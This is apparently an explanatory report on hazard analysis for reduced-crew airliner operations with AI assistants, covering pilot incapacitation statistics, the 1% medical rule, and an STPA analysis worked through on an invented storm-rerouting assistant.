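Suppose the pilot asks the storm-routing assistant to check its own route through the closing gap between two storms. The assistant uses the same outdated weather picture, finds the same gap and confirms the plan. For this error, the check is completely dependent on the original planning, and a more capable model with the same picture would do no better. The check might still catch a slip in the fuel calculation, especially if the software redoes the calculation from scratch.

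Rutten and colleagues raise the same problem about people in their report on SiPO. They warn that a lone pilot, who has to check their own work, could be a common cause of failure, because one false assumption can cause errors in both the action and the check. An assistant that reviews its own plan has much the same problem. THERP's formulas describe people, so applying them to software is only an analogy, but an analyst would struggle to justify assuming anything below high dependence here. As a hypothetical example, if the assistant produced 100 bad routes, an independent checker with a 1% miss rate would let one through, while a highly dependent checker would let through about 50.

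A second AI model helps only as far as it differs from the first. Two models from different companies could still use the same weather feed or pick up the same flaw from similar training data. A much simpler program that compares the route with live radar might be a better check, because it would not rely on an old weather picture. The pilot isn't fully independent either. A pilot who judges the route from the assistant's map has already accepted the assistant's weather picture before the check begins.

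Intent mismatches are also hard to catch because the assistant's plan may itself be safe. A program that checks terrain, fuel and weather would rightly pass a safe southern route around the storm. The danger is that the pilot expects to go north. To catch this, the checker has to know what the pilot expects as well as what the assistant plans. A second pilot who heard the first one agree to the northern route can look at the map and ask why the aircraft is turning south.

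### Detecting incapacitation and taking over

Incapacitation covers everything from sudden death to a pilot who is tired, preoccupied or short of oxygen and doesn't realise it. Rutten, Roelen and colleagues (2024), in *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management*, expect the other pilot to notice a total incapacitation easily. Subtle incapacitation is harder to notice, and airlines train pilots to suspect it when a colleague fails to respond properly to two remarks, or to one remark while the aircraft is well off its normal flight path.

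In 1971, Harper, Kidera and Cullen staged subtle pilot incapacitations in a simulator. The other pilot took 30 seconds to 4 minutes to notice, and 1.5 minutes on average. According to DeJohn and colleagues, a quarter of the sessions ended in a simulated crash, though the crews protested that they would never have let it happen in a real aeroplane.

In the final eMCO report, Rutten and colleagues use the 90-second average as the standard for a machine. This is reasonable in cruise, where an autopilot can normally hold the aircraft steady for that long, but it would be far too slow just after take-off. For single-pilot operations, they want detection to be virtually instantaneous. A human colleague doesn't detect subtle incapacitation that quickly either. The second pilot's great advantage near the ground is being able to act at once after an obvious collapse.

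None of the systems examined could detect incapacitation as reliably as a co-pilot. A camera can measure how long a pilot's eyes stay closed, but a co-pilot can also see sweat, a change in skin colour or an illogical input, and can ask what is wrong. *Aeromedical concerns with extended minimum crew operations* (2025), by the pilots' union ALPA, also concludes that no available algorithm reliably detects incapacitation in flight. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they might miss subtle signs, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

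An incapacitated pilot can already be alone in an airliner's cockpit. Dubois, in *Incapacitated Lufthansa Pilot Alone In The Cockpit, Report Says*, describes a Spanish investigation of a flight on which this happened. The autopilot kept the aircraft under control for about ten minutes, which supports the manufacturers' view that a modern aircraft can fly itself for a while in cruise. But a pilot in an eMCO segment might be alone for two hours or more.

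The person who takes over may also have to get the incapacitated pilot off the controls. In one of DeJohn's cases, the first officer of a Boeing 737 had an alcohol-withdrawal seizure during an approach, pushed the right rudder pedal to the floor and slumped over the controls. The aircraft was turning and had descended to 1,000 feet before flight attendants could pull him away and the captain could regain control. Software might be able to ignore a pilot's inputs, but it would need to identify which ones to ignore.

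A sudden loss of cabin pressure could disable both pilots. At 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask in that time, and Rutten and colleagues are unsure whether this is feasible. Some aircraft can already make an emergency descent automatically, and the eMCO proposals rely on this.

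Single-pilot operations require much more automation. The only pilot could collapse at any moment, including during take-off, so the aircraft would have to be able to finish the flight without a pilot. Rutten and colleagues conclude that the pilot would then spend most of the flight monitoring and would be useful mainly for decisions that nobody had foreseen. The need for such a decision can arise suddenly after hours of boredom.

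### How often pilots become incapacitated

In US accident data from 1980 to 1989, 32 pilot incapacitations on charter and other on-demand flights led to 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. Scheduled airlines had 51 incapacitations, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. These figures come from an FAA advisory circular cited by Rutten and colleagues.

The contrast is striking but probably exaggerates the benefit of a second pilot. If the single-pilot cases came from accident files, they would leave out any pilot who felt ill but landed safely. The two groups also flew different aircraft under different medical and training rules. The 51 recoveries are still good evidence that a second pilot can usually take over, but they don't show that every lone pilot who becomes incapacitated will crash.

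DeJohn and colleagues found 39 incapacitations in nearly 86 million flight hours on US airlines between 1993 and 1998, a rate of 0.45 per million hours. The EASA study's incapacitation report gives this rate correctly, but the later single-pilot report gives it as 0.45 per *10* million hours, which is ten times too low.

Anyone who uses the mistaken rate will underestimate the risk of flying with one pilot. US airlines flew about 14 million hours a year in that period. Each aircraft had at least two pilots, so the rate for one pilot was roughly half of 0.45 per million hours. If every flight had carried only one pilot, about three incapacitations a year would have left nobody to take over. The mistaken rate would suggest one every three years.

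DeJohn's rate also covers more than sudden collapses, since the 39 cases include kidney stones, possible food poisoning and trapped intestinal gas as well as heart attacks and seizures. Simons and colleagues estimated the rate of sudden and complete incapacitation from death and hospital statistics for the general population, adjusted for the better health of pilots. Their estimates for ages 55 to 64, as cited by Rutten and colleagues, range from 0.06 to 1.04 per million hours. The final eMCO report presents about one per million hours as the established figure for this age group, but that is the top of the range.

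Subtle incapacitation seems to be far more common. In the study's survey of 6,300 pilots, respondents had noticed it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, thousands of times DeJohn's rate. The survey did not define the term, so respondents probably counted many pilots who were simply exhausted. Fatigue was the most common problem they described, and many had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so. On the other hand, respondents could not report cases they had failed to notice.

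The survey may also overstate the problem. Respondents reported taking over from a *totally* incapacitated colleague an average of 0.05 times per year of experience. At their average of about 500 flight hours a year, this is roughly once every 10,000 hours, more than 200 times DeJohn's rate for all incapacitations. Pilots who had seen a colleague impaired may have been more likely to respond, and a few extreme answers raised the averages. One respondent's answers implied more than 13 such takeovers a year. The survey is therefore better evidence that impairment is common than of its exact rate.

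### The 1% rule

Aviation doctors use the 1% rule to decide whether someone with, say, a heart condition may fly as part of a two-pilot crew. The rule allows a pilot to fly if the chance of incapacitation over the next year is no more than about 1%. The usual derivation starts from an accident target and works backward:

1. Airliners should have no more than one fatal accident per 10 million flight hours from all causes, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
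2. Pilot incapacitation should cause no more than a hundredth of those accidents, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.
3. About a tenth of the flight, around take-off and landing, is so critical that a sudden incapacitation could cause a crash before the other pilot reacts.
4. When an incapacitation happens in that tenth, the other pilot fails to save the aircraft about one time in 100.

If *r* is the pilot's risk of incapacitation per hour, the target becomes:

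*r* × 1/10 × 1/100 ≤ 10⁻⁹

So *r* can be at most 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, per hour. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that limit comes to about 0.9%, rounded to 1%.

The most doubtful number is the one in 100. It rests largely on Chapman's 1984 study of more than 1,300 simulated incapacitations at critical moments. By DeJohn's account, observers judged that an accident would have followed in 2 of the 800 exercises with no other failure and in 8 of the 500 that also included a major system failure. Overall, this is about one in 130, so one in 100 is slightly cautious. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine* calls Chapman's study the most comprehensive to date and says that training two-pilot crews can virtually eliminate the risk from physical incapacitation.

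But Chapman's crews knew an incapacitation was coming at some point in the exercise. Harper's crews crashed in a quarter of their sessions. Replacing one in 100 with one in four in the formula would lower the yearly limit from 1% to 0.04%. This is probably too pessimistic, since pilots now get regular incapacitation training, but it shows how much the rule depends on the second pilot's performance. There are still too few cases from real flights to settle the question. None of DeJohn's 39 incapacitations led to an accident, but the true accident rate per incapacitation could have been as high as 7%.

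With only one pilot, the one-in-100 factor drops out of the formula because nobody can take over. A pilot at the 1% limit would then cause a fatal accident every 10 million hours, which is the entire allowance for accidents from all causes. Unless the aircraft can land itself, the one-in-ten factor drops out too, because incapacitation in cruise would also be fatal. The accident rate would then be one per million hours, 1,000 times the target for incapacitation.

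Stricter medical examinations could not close that gap. A pilot flying alone would need a risk of no more than one per *billion* hours to meet the target. Even the lowest of Simons's estimates for pilots aged 25 to 34, the healthiest group, is slightly above that.

Extended minimum-crew operations would keep much more of the protection. Both pilots are at the controls for take-off and landing, and the resting pilot can land if the other collapses in cruise. The factor of 1,000 could remain largely intact, but only if something detects the incapacitation and keeps the aircraft safe until the resting pilot is fit to fly.

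### When the second pilot doesn't help

DeJohn and colleagues attribute US airlines' good record with pilot incapacitations mainly to the second pilot. A pilot's medical problem seriously endangered the aircraft on seven flights, and on five of them the other pilot took over and landed safely.

On the other two, the affected pilot stayed at the controls and the aircraft crashed. One was the DC-8 with the exhausted crew. The other was an MD-88 whose captain was wearing contact lenses that corrected one eye for distance and the other for reading. Approaching over water in rain and fog, the captain thought the aircraft was higher than it was and flew it into the approach lights, even though a first officer was in the next seat. In both accidents, the impairment was too subtle for anyone to treat as an emergency, which led DeJohn and colleagues to suggest that subtle impairment may be more dangerous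 than an obvious collapse.

Noticing a problem may not be enough either. The captain of an Airbus A300 had a stroke during an approach and failed to ask for the landing gear. When the first officer questioned this, the captain only nodded. After they landed, the captain applied take-off power on the taxiway. The first officer reduced it, the captain applied it again, and the first officer shut down the engines. Rutten and colleagues point out that taking over is difficult when an impaired colleague denies that anything is wrong.

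Rank can make it harder for a first officer to act on a cross-check. In January 1982, the first officer of Air Florida flight 90 remarked several times during a snowy take-off from Washington that the engine readings didn't look right. The captain continued, and the aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac, killing 78 people. The first officer had done the cross-check correctly but did not stop the take-off. An AI assistant would have no career at risk and might object more firmly. But a captain can overrule software at least as easily as they can overrule a first officer, particularly if the software has given false alarms before.

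A second pilot can also be a threat. In 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing everyone aboard.

On 30 September 2026, the co-pilot of a flydubai flight to Israel attacked the captain with the cockpit's emergency axe, according to investigators in the United Arab Emirates. Al-Monitor's *UAE investigators say flydubai co-pilot was planning 'terrorist act'* (2026) reports that the captain managed to open the cockpit door, and passengers and crew overpowered the co-pilot. The aircraft made an emergency landing in Saudi Arabia. The investigators accuse the co-pilot of trying to take control of the aircraft (Deccan Chronicle, *UAE Says FlyDubai Co-pilot Attacked Captain with Cockpit's Crash Axe*, 2026), and the alleged target was Ben Gurion Airport (Pavithran, *flydubai incident*, 2026). In their first account,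 the investigators called the attack a planned terrorist act but gave no motive.

The flydubai captain would have faced no threat from a co-pilot if flying alone. But if a lone pilot had the co-pilot's intention, nobody else would be in the cockpit to resist or open the door. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one halves the number of pilots who might attack a flight, but it also removes the person best placed to stop an attack. There are too few cases to estimate which effect is larger.

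## Describing the operation and finding unsafe control actions

A lone pilot who is unsure whether the autopilot is handling a task has no second pilot to ask, so an assessment team has to specify in writing whether the pilot or the autopilot handles each task before it looks for hazards.

Safety risk management begins with a system description. For a conventional autopilot, the description can mostly list equipment and functions. For an assistant that takes the initiative, it should also record, for every task, who may propose an action, who must consent, who acts, who can veto, how the pilot takes back control, and what each party learns along the way. The team can catch any confusion over whether silence counts as consent early on by completing this record and showing it to pilots.

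### Dividing the work task by task

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) gives teams a starting point. In the FAA's view, designers automate specific tasks rather than whole aircraft, so a phrase like "autonomous aircraft" is too broad to base requirements on. Even "navigating" may need to be split into smaller tasks.

The FAA sorts tasks into four categories. Assistive automation helps the pilot with a task but can't do it alone. Supervised automation does the task while the pilot monitors it and is ready to take over. Alternative automation needs no monitoring while it runs, though the pilot may have to do the task in conditions the automation can't handle. With autonomous automation, the pilot has no means of doing the task, so the automation must handle every possible condition.

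The category helps determine how reliable the system must be and what qualifications the pilot needs. It can also expose a weak assumption. For example, a manufacturer might class an assistant's route-flying as supervised, but a lone pilot who spends two minutes arguing with a controller over the radio can do little to supervise it. During that time, the airline is using the assistant as alternative automation, although nobody has shown that it is reliable enough for that.

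The categories leave out consent, vetoes, handovers and the work of monitoring, so the team has to add them. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a NASA-led paper on electric air taxis, describes cases in which one party has the authority to do a task and another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible party then has to monitor, which takes time and information.

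Neogi and colleagues report a Penn State simulation of a drone delivery service with 60 flights in a day. One drone had a degraded battery that would eventually leave it without enough energy to finish a flight. No form of monitoring detected the problem perfectly. Accuracy depended on which agent had which information and when it checked, and busy agents put off checks until it was too late. Although these were simulated agents, not pilots, the result is a good reason to list monitoring as a separate task.

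### The weather-rerouting assistant

The following example and its numbers are invented. An airliner is cruising at night under extended minimum-crew operations, with one pilot at the controls while the other sleeps. A line of storms lies ahead, and the pilot at the controls tells the assistant, "Take us around that weather."

The assistant plans a route, shows it on the map and loads it into the flight computer. If the pilot doesn't cancel within 30 seconds, the assistant commands the autopilot to fly the route. The assistant then keeps checking the weather, changes the route when it finds a better one, and returns to the original route once the aircraft has passed the storms. The pilot can press a cancel button or select a heading directly on the autopilot. Leaving the cleared route normally requires the air traffic controller's approval, which the pilot requests by radio.

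A first draft of the system description might look like this:

| Task | Proposes | Consents | Acts | Can veto | Pilot takes back control by | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a route around the storms | Assistant | Pilot, by 30 seconds' silence | Assistant | Pilot | Pressing cancel | Pilot sees the route on the map |
| Get clearance | Pilot | Controller | Pilot | Controller | Not applicable | Pilot hears the answer; assistant doesn't |
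| Steer along the route | Assistant | Pilot, by the same silence | Autopilot | Pilot | Selecting a heading | Pilot sees the autopilot mode |
| Change the route | Assistant | *Not stated* | Assistant | Pilot | Pressing cancel | The line on the map moves |
| Return to the original route | Assistant | *Not stated* | Autopilot | Pilot | Selecting a heading | *Not stated* |
| Wake the resting pilot | Pilot | Nobody | Pilot | Nobody | Not applicable | Resting pilot hears a bell |

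The draft already has two serious problems. Nobody has decided whether the pilot must consent to a changed route, and the assistant cannot detect whether the controller has approved the original route.

The FAA's framework also advises against the word "assistant", and its roadmap rejects "copilot". The name matters less when a table like this one lists what the software does.

### Losses and hazards

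System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for finding unsafe commands and missing feedback between controllers, whether human or machine. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the need for it with an incident involving US Navy aircraft. In a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software's designers had programmed it to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead. Every component had worked, and apparently nobody involved knew about the substitution rule.

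An STPA team begins by naming the losses it wants to prevent. Here they are death or injury and damage to the aircraft. The team then lists the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The rerouting example has at least three:

- **H1:** The aircraft flies within 20 nautical miles of a severe storm.
- **H2:** The aircraft comes closer to another aircraft than the separation rules allow.
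- **H3:** The aircraft has too little fuel to reach a suitable airport with its required reserve.

Negating each hazard gives a constraint. For example, H3 becomes the rule that the aircraft must always have enough fuel to reach a suitable airport with its reserve intact.

"The assistant misunderstands the pilot" doesn't belong on this list. Leveson and Thomas consider naming a cause or a component at this stage a common mistake, because it narrows the search too early. This can confuse teams that also follow the FAA's order, whose broader definition of a hazard includes an intent mismatch. A team can use both methods by recording the mismatch as a hazard in its SRM file and as a cause in its STPA, and linking the two entries.

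### The control structure

The team next draws a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. Each controller has a process model, which is the information it treats as true when choosing commands. For a person this is a mental model, and for software it is stored data and assumptions. Thomas's (2020) slides about the Asiana crash show the pilot flying as a controller who uses such a model to command pitch, roll and throttle. The pilot's model was wrong about the autothrottle in that crash.

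In the rerouting example, the structure has these parts, from the top down:

- The **air traffic controller** approves or refuses route changes. The controller sees the aircraft's position and hears the pilot's requests, but can't see the assistant's plan.
- The airline's **dispatcher**, on the ground, sends the pilot weather reports and route advice and receives the aircraft's position and fuel.
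- The **pilot** instructs the assistant, cancels its routes and can bypass it by commanding the autopilot directly. Feedback comes from the map, the autopilot display, the radar and the movement of the aircraft.
- The **resting pilot** commands nothing while asleep and receives only the bell.
- The **assistant** commands the autopilot by loading and activating routes. It receives weather data, position, fuel and the pilot's inputs.
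- The **autopilot** moves the flight controls and reports its mode.

Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing this diagram can make flaws obvious. Here, the pilot and the assistant can both command the autopilot, and the description has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The assistant might treat a heading selected by the pilot as a brief adjustment and soon steer back to its own route. The controller also lacks feedback about the assistant's plan, and will learn of a change only when the aircraft turns or the pilot reports it.

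### Unsafe control actions

For every command in the diagram, the team asks when it would be dangerous to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Leveson and Thomas say these categories are provably complete, but analysts still have to think of the situations in which each command becomes dangerous.

| No. | Type | Unsafe action | Hazard |
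|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not given | The assistant offers no new route when a storm spreads across the current one. | H1 |
| 2 | Given wrongly | The assistant activates a route through a gap that will close before the aircraft arrives. | H1 |
| 3 | Given wrongly | The assistant switches to a southern route when the controller has approved only the northern one. | H2 |
| 4 | Wrong order | The assistant starts the turn before the controller has approved it. | H2 |
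| 5 | Stopped too soon | The assistant stops avoiding a storm and turns back while the storm is still alongside. | H1 |
| 6 | Applied too long | The assistant keeps flying a detour after the spare fuel has run out. | H3 |
| 7 | Not given | The pilot doesn't cancel a route that leads into a storm. | H1 |
| 8 | Too late | The pilot wakes the resting pilot only when the aircraft is already among the storms. | H1 |
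| 9 | Unsafe together | The pilot accepts a lower altitude, which burns more fuel, while the assistant chooses a longer route. The fuel would cover either change but not both. | H3 |
| 10 | Unsafe together | The pilot leaves the clearance request to the assistant, and the assistant leaves it to the pilot. | H2 |

Each entry describes the real situation, not what someone believed about it. "The assistant turns because its data wrongly show a clearance" would mix the unsafe action with one of its causes. The team keeps an entry even if a safeguard exists. For example, the pilot would probably see the closing gap in row 2 on the radar, but the team can't delete that entry for this reason, since row 7 covers the night when the pilot doesn't see it.

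An accident report might call row 7 pilot error. STPA treats a person's failure to act the same way as a machine's, so the team has to ask what would lead a competent pilot to leave the route alone. The pilot might be on the radio, trust the assistant's weather data, or not realise that silence counts as consent.

Rows 9 and 10 are harder to find because an analyst who checks one command at a time may see nothing wrong. Kopeikin's 2024 MIT thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, extends STPA to search for dangerous combinations of actions and omissions. The extended method, STPA-Teaming, covers gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. Row 10 is a gap because neither party makes the request, although either could safely omit it if the other made it.

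The number of command combinations grows quickly. If the pilot and the assistant had ten commands each, there would be 100 pairs to check, even before considering timing. Kopeikin's algorithm keeps the number manageable by first grouping commands at a more abstract level. He applied the method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single case analysed by the method's inventor.

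Such combinations may also become more common. Neogi and colleagues describe an MIT review of 101 interactions between components of aerospace systems. Designs not yet in service tended to have more of the complicated kinds of collaboration, such as authority that shifts during a task. The researchers did not choose a representative sample, so the review only suggests a trend.

### From mistaken beliefs to requirements

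The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. Equipment can fail, and a procedure or algorithm can be wrong. A controller's process model can also be wrong, because the feedback was incorrect, late or missing, or because the controller misread or ignored it.

In row 4, the aircraft turns before the controller has approved the route. The pilot sees the proposed route, finds it sensible and calls the controller on a busy frequency. The pilot expects the assistant to wait, since no crew would normally turn without permission. But while talking to the controller, the pilot says nothing to the assistant, which has no information about the clearance and treats 30 seconds of silence as consent.

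The requirement on clearances should be specific enough to test: *The assistant must not command a turn away from the cleared route until the pilot has confirmed the controller's approval or ordered an immediate turn.* A requirement to "take account of clearances" would be too vague. Testers could delay the controller's answer by two, five and ten minutes without pressing the confirm button, and the design would fail if the aircraft turned. The pilot can order an immediate turn because, in an emergency, waiting for permission could be more dangerous than turning.

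Row 3 starts with a northern route that both the pilot and the controller have approved. New weather data arrive, and the assistant finds a southern route that is shorter and clear of storms. The pilot understands the earlier approval to cover only the northern route, but the software treats it as approval for any route that satisfies the original instruction, "take us around that weather", as the southern route does. The only feedback is a line moving on the map while the pilot is checking the fuel.

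The team could require that *after the pilot accepts a route, the assistant must not switch to the other side of a storm until the pilot accepts the change with a separate action.* Testers could send the new weather data while the pilot is busy and check that the aircraft stays on the northern route.

This requirement becomes a problem if the northern route closes and the pilot doesn't answer, because staying on that route is then dangerous. At 480 knots the aircraft covers eight nautical miles a minute, so an assistant that allowed five minutes for an answer would have to ask at least 40 nautical miles before the last safe point to turn. If there was still no answer, it would need a fallback, such as turning away from the storm and waking the resting pilot. The fallback is a new command, so the team has to ask the same four questions about it. A turn away from the storm could, for example,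 lead toward another aircraft.

Both explanations depend on guesses about what a pilot would believe. A workshop in which pilots predict the assistant's next action can replace some of those guesses with evidence.

### What failure-based methods find and miss

Most aircraft safety engineers already use two other methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they trace the effects of each component's failure. In a functional hazard assessment (FHA), they ask what would happen if each function of the aircraft were lost or went wrong.

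For the rerouting assistant, an FMEA would cover a dead weather receiver or a corrupted fuel reading, probably in more detail than STPA would. But the FMEA would reveal little about the southern route in row 3, because nothing has failed.

An FHA would come closer. It might contain the entry "assistant selects a route through a storm; pilot sees the storm on radar and cancels". The pilot's response is the most important part of that entry. According to Neogi and colleagues, the industry standard for these assessments requires analysts to describe the crew's expected response, and it implicitly assumes the traditional relationship, in which the aircraft is the pilot's tool. A separate human factors team usually supplies that response, but the industry has no agreed guide to checking it. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked the responsible standards committees to address this,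 and a subcommittee has begun drafting reports.

Neogi and colleagues add that a team may not be able to count on the pilot if there is too little time to respond, if the pilot doesn't know what is happening, or if the necessary skills have faded. A team that accounted for these conditions in its FHA would find row 7 but would probably still miss row 3, because a safe route is not a malfunction.

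| Method | Starts from | Finds well | Tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A component that fails | Broken parts and their effects | Harm when every part works | Going through every component |
| FHA | A function that is lost or wrong | The severity of each malfunction | Correct behaviour that the pilot didn't expect | Justifying the expected crew response |
| STPA | A command in a particular situation | Conflicts, missing feedback, mistaken beliefs | Some component failures; gives no probabilities | Managing and reviewing a very long list |

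Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, and that it cost much less. Both helped to develop or teach the method, and at least one comparison had a different result. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of a collision avoidance system in which STPA found more software errors but FMEA found more component failures. That study's researchers concluded that the two methods complemented each other.

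There is also little evidence on how long STPA takes. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) mentions a study of a four-wheel-drive system in which STPA was much faster than the alternatives. But a car's drivetrain has far fewer controllers than an airline operation, and the time needed depends heavily on where the team stops the analysis.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) summarises a joint evaluation by civil aviation authorities. The slides for *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) list specialists from the FAA, EASA, NASA, Brazil's regulator and the International Civil Aviation Organization. According to Elizebeth and colleagues, the evaluation concluded that STPA can identify relevant interactions and scenarios that current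 practice cannot. The evaluation was not fully independent, because Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, but the specialists came from the bodies that would have to accept the results.

A manufacturer can't replace its FHA with STPA because STPA doesn't produce the severity ratings that certification requires. For an assistant, it is sensible to run both analyses and compare them. Wherever the FHA relies on the pilot to notice something, the STPA should include an entry for the case where the pilot misses it.

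### Air taxis and the problem of long lists

Elizebeth and colleagues applied STPA to planned electric air taxi flights between London Heliport and Silverstone Aerodrome, in work funded by the UK Department for Transport. They drew five control structures, from regulatory preparation to landing, and found 317 unsafe control actions. They took 110 of these through the last step of STPA, which produced 377 causal factors and 432 requirements. After removing duplicates and setting priorities, they had 124 requirements. Existing rules and procedures did not cover 56 of them, and 27 of those gaps also affected helicopters already in service.

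The diagram showed one gap directly, which was that controllers received no feedback when an aircraft strayed from its flight plan. A controller might therefore clear an air taxi onward without knowing that another aircraft was off its plan. The team proposed an automatic alert for aircraft whose position, altitude or speed was not as expected.

The study is good evidence that STPA can handle an operation with many organisations, but weaker evidence about AI assistants, because the team assumed a pilot aboard and no autonomous flight, and did not analyse the inside of the aircraft. The study also shows practical problems with the method. In some cases one person reviewed the results for a whole organisation, experts gave the same unsafe action very different scores, and the ranking took so long that the team built software to help.

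*A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to rank unsafe control actions. Each action gets a severity score from 1 to 20 and a score for its controller's place in the hierarchy. Experts then judge matters such as how likely the action is and how easily someone would detect it. Because the experts disagree, the team runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly varied scores to show how much the ranking changes. The simulation can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

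The severity scale gives minor injuries a score of 10 and a serious loss of customer satisfaction a score of 12. Stakeholders may reasonably want to track both, but a team preparing a safety approval should rank business losses separately from injuries.

A more basic problem is that experts rank the unsafe actions before anyone looks for their causes. The researchers left 207 of the 317 unsafe actions for later. In the rerouting example, experts might give row 3 a low priority because both routes avoid the storm. The danger becomes clear only when someone asks what the pilot and the controller believe at that moment. A team that has to cut its list could first look briefly at the causes of any action that changes what another party expects, even if the action seems harmless.

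### Analysing paired decision loops

STPA covers the whole operation, but its diagram doesn't show how fast each party works. Larwood and colleagues look more closely at a single exchange between a person and a machine. They draw two loops side by side, each with four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. Analysts then mark every point where one loop passes something to the other, apply a general list of possible failures, adapt it to the case, and trace the causes and effects of each failure.

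The first part of the list covers the person, who may use the machine's output as the designers intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it. The second covers the output itself, including its accuracy, bias, stability and stated confidence, and how it changes near the system's design limits.

In the rerouting example, the pilot observes what the assistant decides. Suppose the assistant updates its plan every 20 seconds and the pilot needs 40 seconds to study a route. The pilot could press "accept" for the northern route just after the assistant has replaced it with the southern one. An analyst using STPA might find this problem under wrong timing, but an analyst comparing the two loops would be unlikely to miss it. The assistant could freeze a proposal while the pilot considers it, or tie the pilot's consent to one specific version.

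Larwood and colleagues also ask whether the next stage in a loop amplifies or dampens a failure. If small changes in the weather make the assistant alternate between north and south, the designers could let it switch only when the other side's advantage exceeds a set margin. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid turning on and off constantly.

The method is new, and its only worked example is a fictional air traffic control system. Larwood and colleagues do not present the method as a replacement for established safety analysis. It focuses on exchanges between a person and a machine, so an analyst using it could easily overlook the controller who has approved only one of the routes. It is probably most useful for examining the busiest links in an STPA diagram.

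### When the description is wrong

All these methods depend on the description of the operation. Neogi and colleagues report that a team at Iowa State University studied safety analyses based on engineering models. The team found that an analysis can't be trusted to show that a system is safe if its model leaves out a dangerous scenario.

Suppose the concept of operations, the document that sets out who does what, when and under which conditions, states only that "the pilot supervises the assistant". One analyst takes this to mean that the pilot approves every route, and concentrates on pilots who approve a bad one. Another assumes that the pilot steps in only when something looks wrong, and concentrates on pilots who step in too late. Both analyses could be careful and still assume different divisions of work between the pilot and the assistant. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in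 Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* describes Norwegian missions with several drones in which observers recorded unclear roles and misaligned intent between the operators and the autonomous agents. To avoid such ambiguity, analysts should not begin while the table of tasks still contains "not stated".

Leaving out a controller can harm the analysis as much as describing the operation vaguely. Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with a simple diagram that shows two or three pilots as a single "flight crew". That works for an ordinary airliner. In extended minimum-crew operations, however, it would put the pilot at the controls and the sleeping pilot in the same box, and the analyst would never ask who wakes the sleeping pilot or what that pilot needs to know on arrival.

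The team can easily forget people on the ground too. The FAA wants system descriptions to include functions outside the aircraft, and it wants one party to take responsibility for the whole system. If the team leaves out the dispatcher, it won't consider what happens when the dispatcher advises a southern route while the assistant is flying a northern one.

Analysts probably forget the company that trains the assistant more often than any other controller. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems that use machine learning. Only two modelled the development process as well as the system in operation, so the others could easily miss causes in the training data. In the rerouting example, a diagram that begins in the cockpit leaves out the supplier who retrains the assistant. The team could write a sound rule against changing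 sides without consent, but nobody would be responsible for checking that the retrained assistant still follows it.

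## Finding hazards from what the pilot expects

An STPA team starts from an unsafe action and works backward to the mistaken belief that might explain it. The Swedish air navigation provider LFV and the manufacturer Saab published a workshop method in 2024 that starts with the belief instead. Controllers or pilots list what they expect an automated system to do and why, then look for ways those expectations could be wrong.

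LFV wanted a new method because the existing ones gave its safety assessors little help. *Stressing Safety Assessment Methods by Higher Levels of Automation* (Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 17 methods and found that 15 gave no explicit help in identifying automation surprise. In a fault tree, for example, an analyst can enter "pilot misunderstands the autopilot" as an event and trace its causes, but has to think of the event first. STPA was the main exception, because its diagrams put the operator and the automation in the same control loop.

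The figure is rough. In *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) call their review preliminary and count 16 methods in one place and 17 in another. They judged the methods by their descriptions and did not test what a good analyst could find with each one. But they also note that fault trees and FMEA have known limits when applied to software, AI and human factors.

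### Hazards of a system that works

Safety specialists had noticed this gap long before. *Guidelines for the identification of hazards* (de Jong, 2004) calls a hazard "functionally unimaginable" if analysts would struggle to find it by listing a system's functions and asking how each could fail. One example is a controller relying too heavily on an alarm because it works well.

EUROCONTROL's *Guidance Material* on identifying hazards, adapted from de Jong's report, describes a plan for taxiing aircraft to cross a runway in use. An alarm would warn the controller if an aircraft strayed onto the runway. Two brainstorming sessions and a search of incident databases produced about 100 hazards. In one, a pilot waits for the wake of the previous aircraft to disperse, treats the end of the wait as the signal to go, and takes off without clearance. In another, a pilot gets lost among the taxiways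 and enters the runway by mistake.

Surprising hazards like these carried the largest risks, and even a perfect alarm and a perfect controller would not have reduced them much. The planners later chose a design with fewer crossings, simpler taxiways and no alarm.

### The mismatch is the hazard

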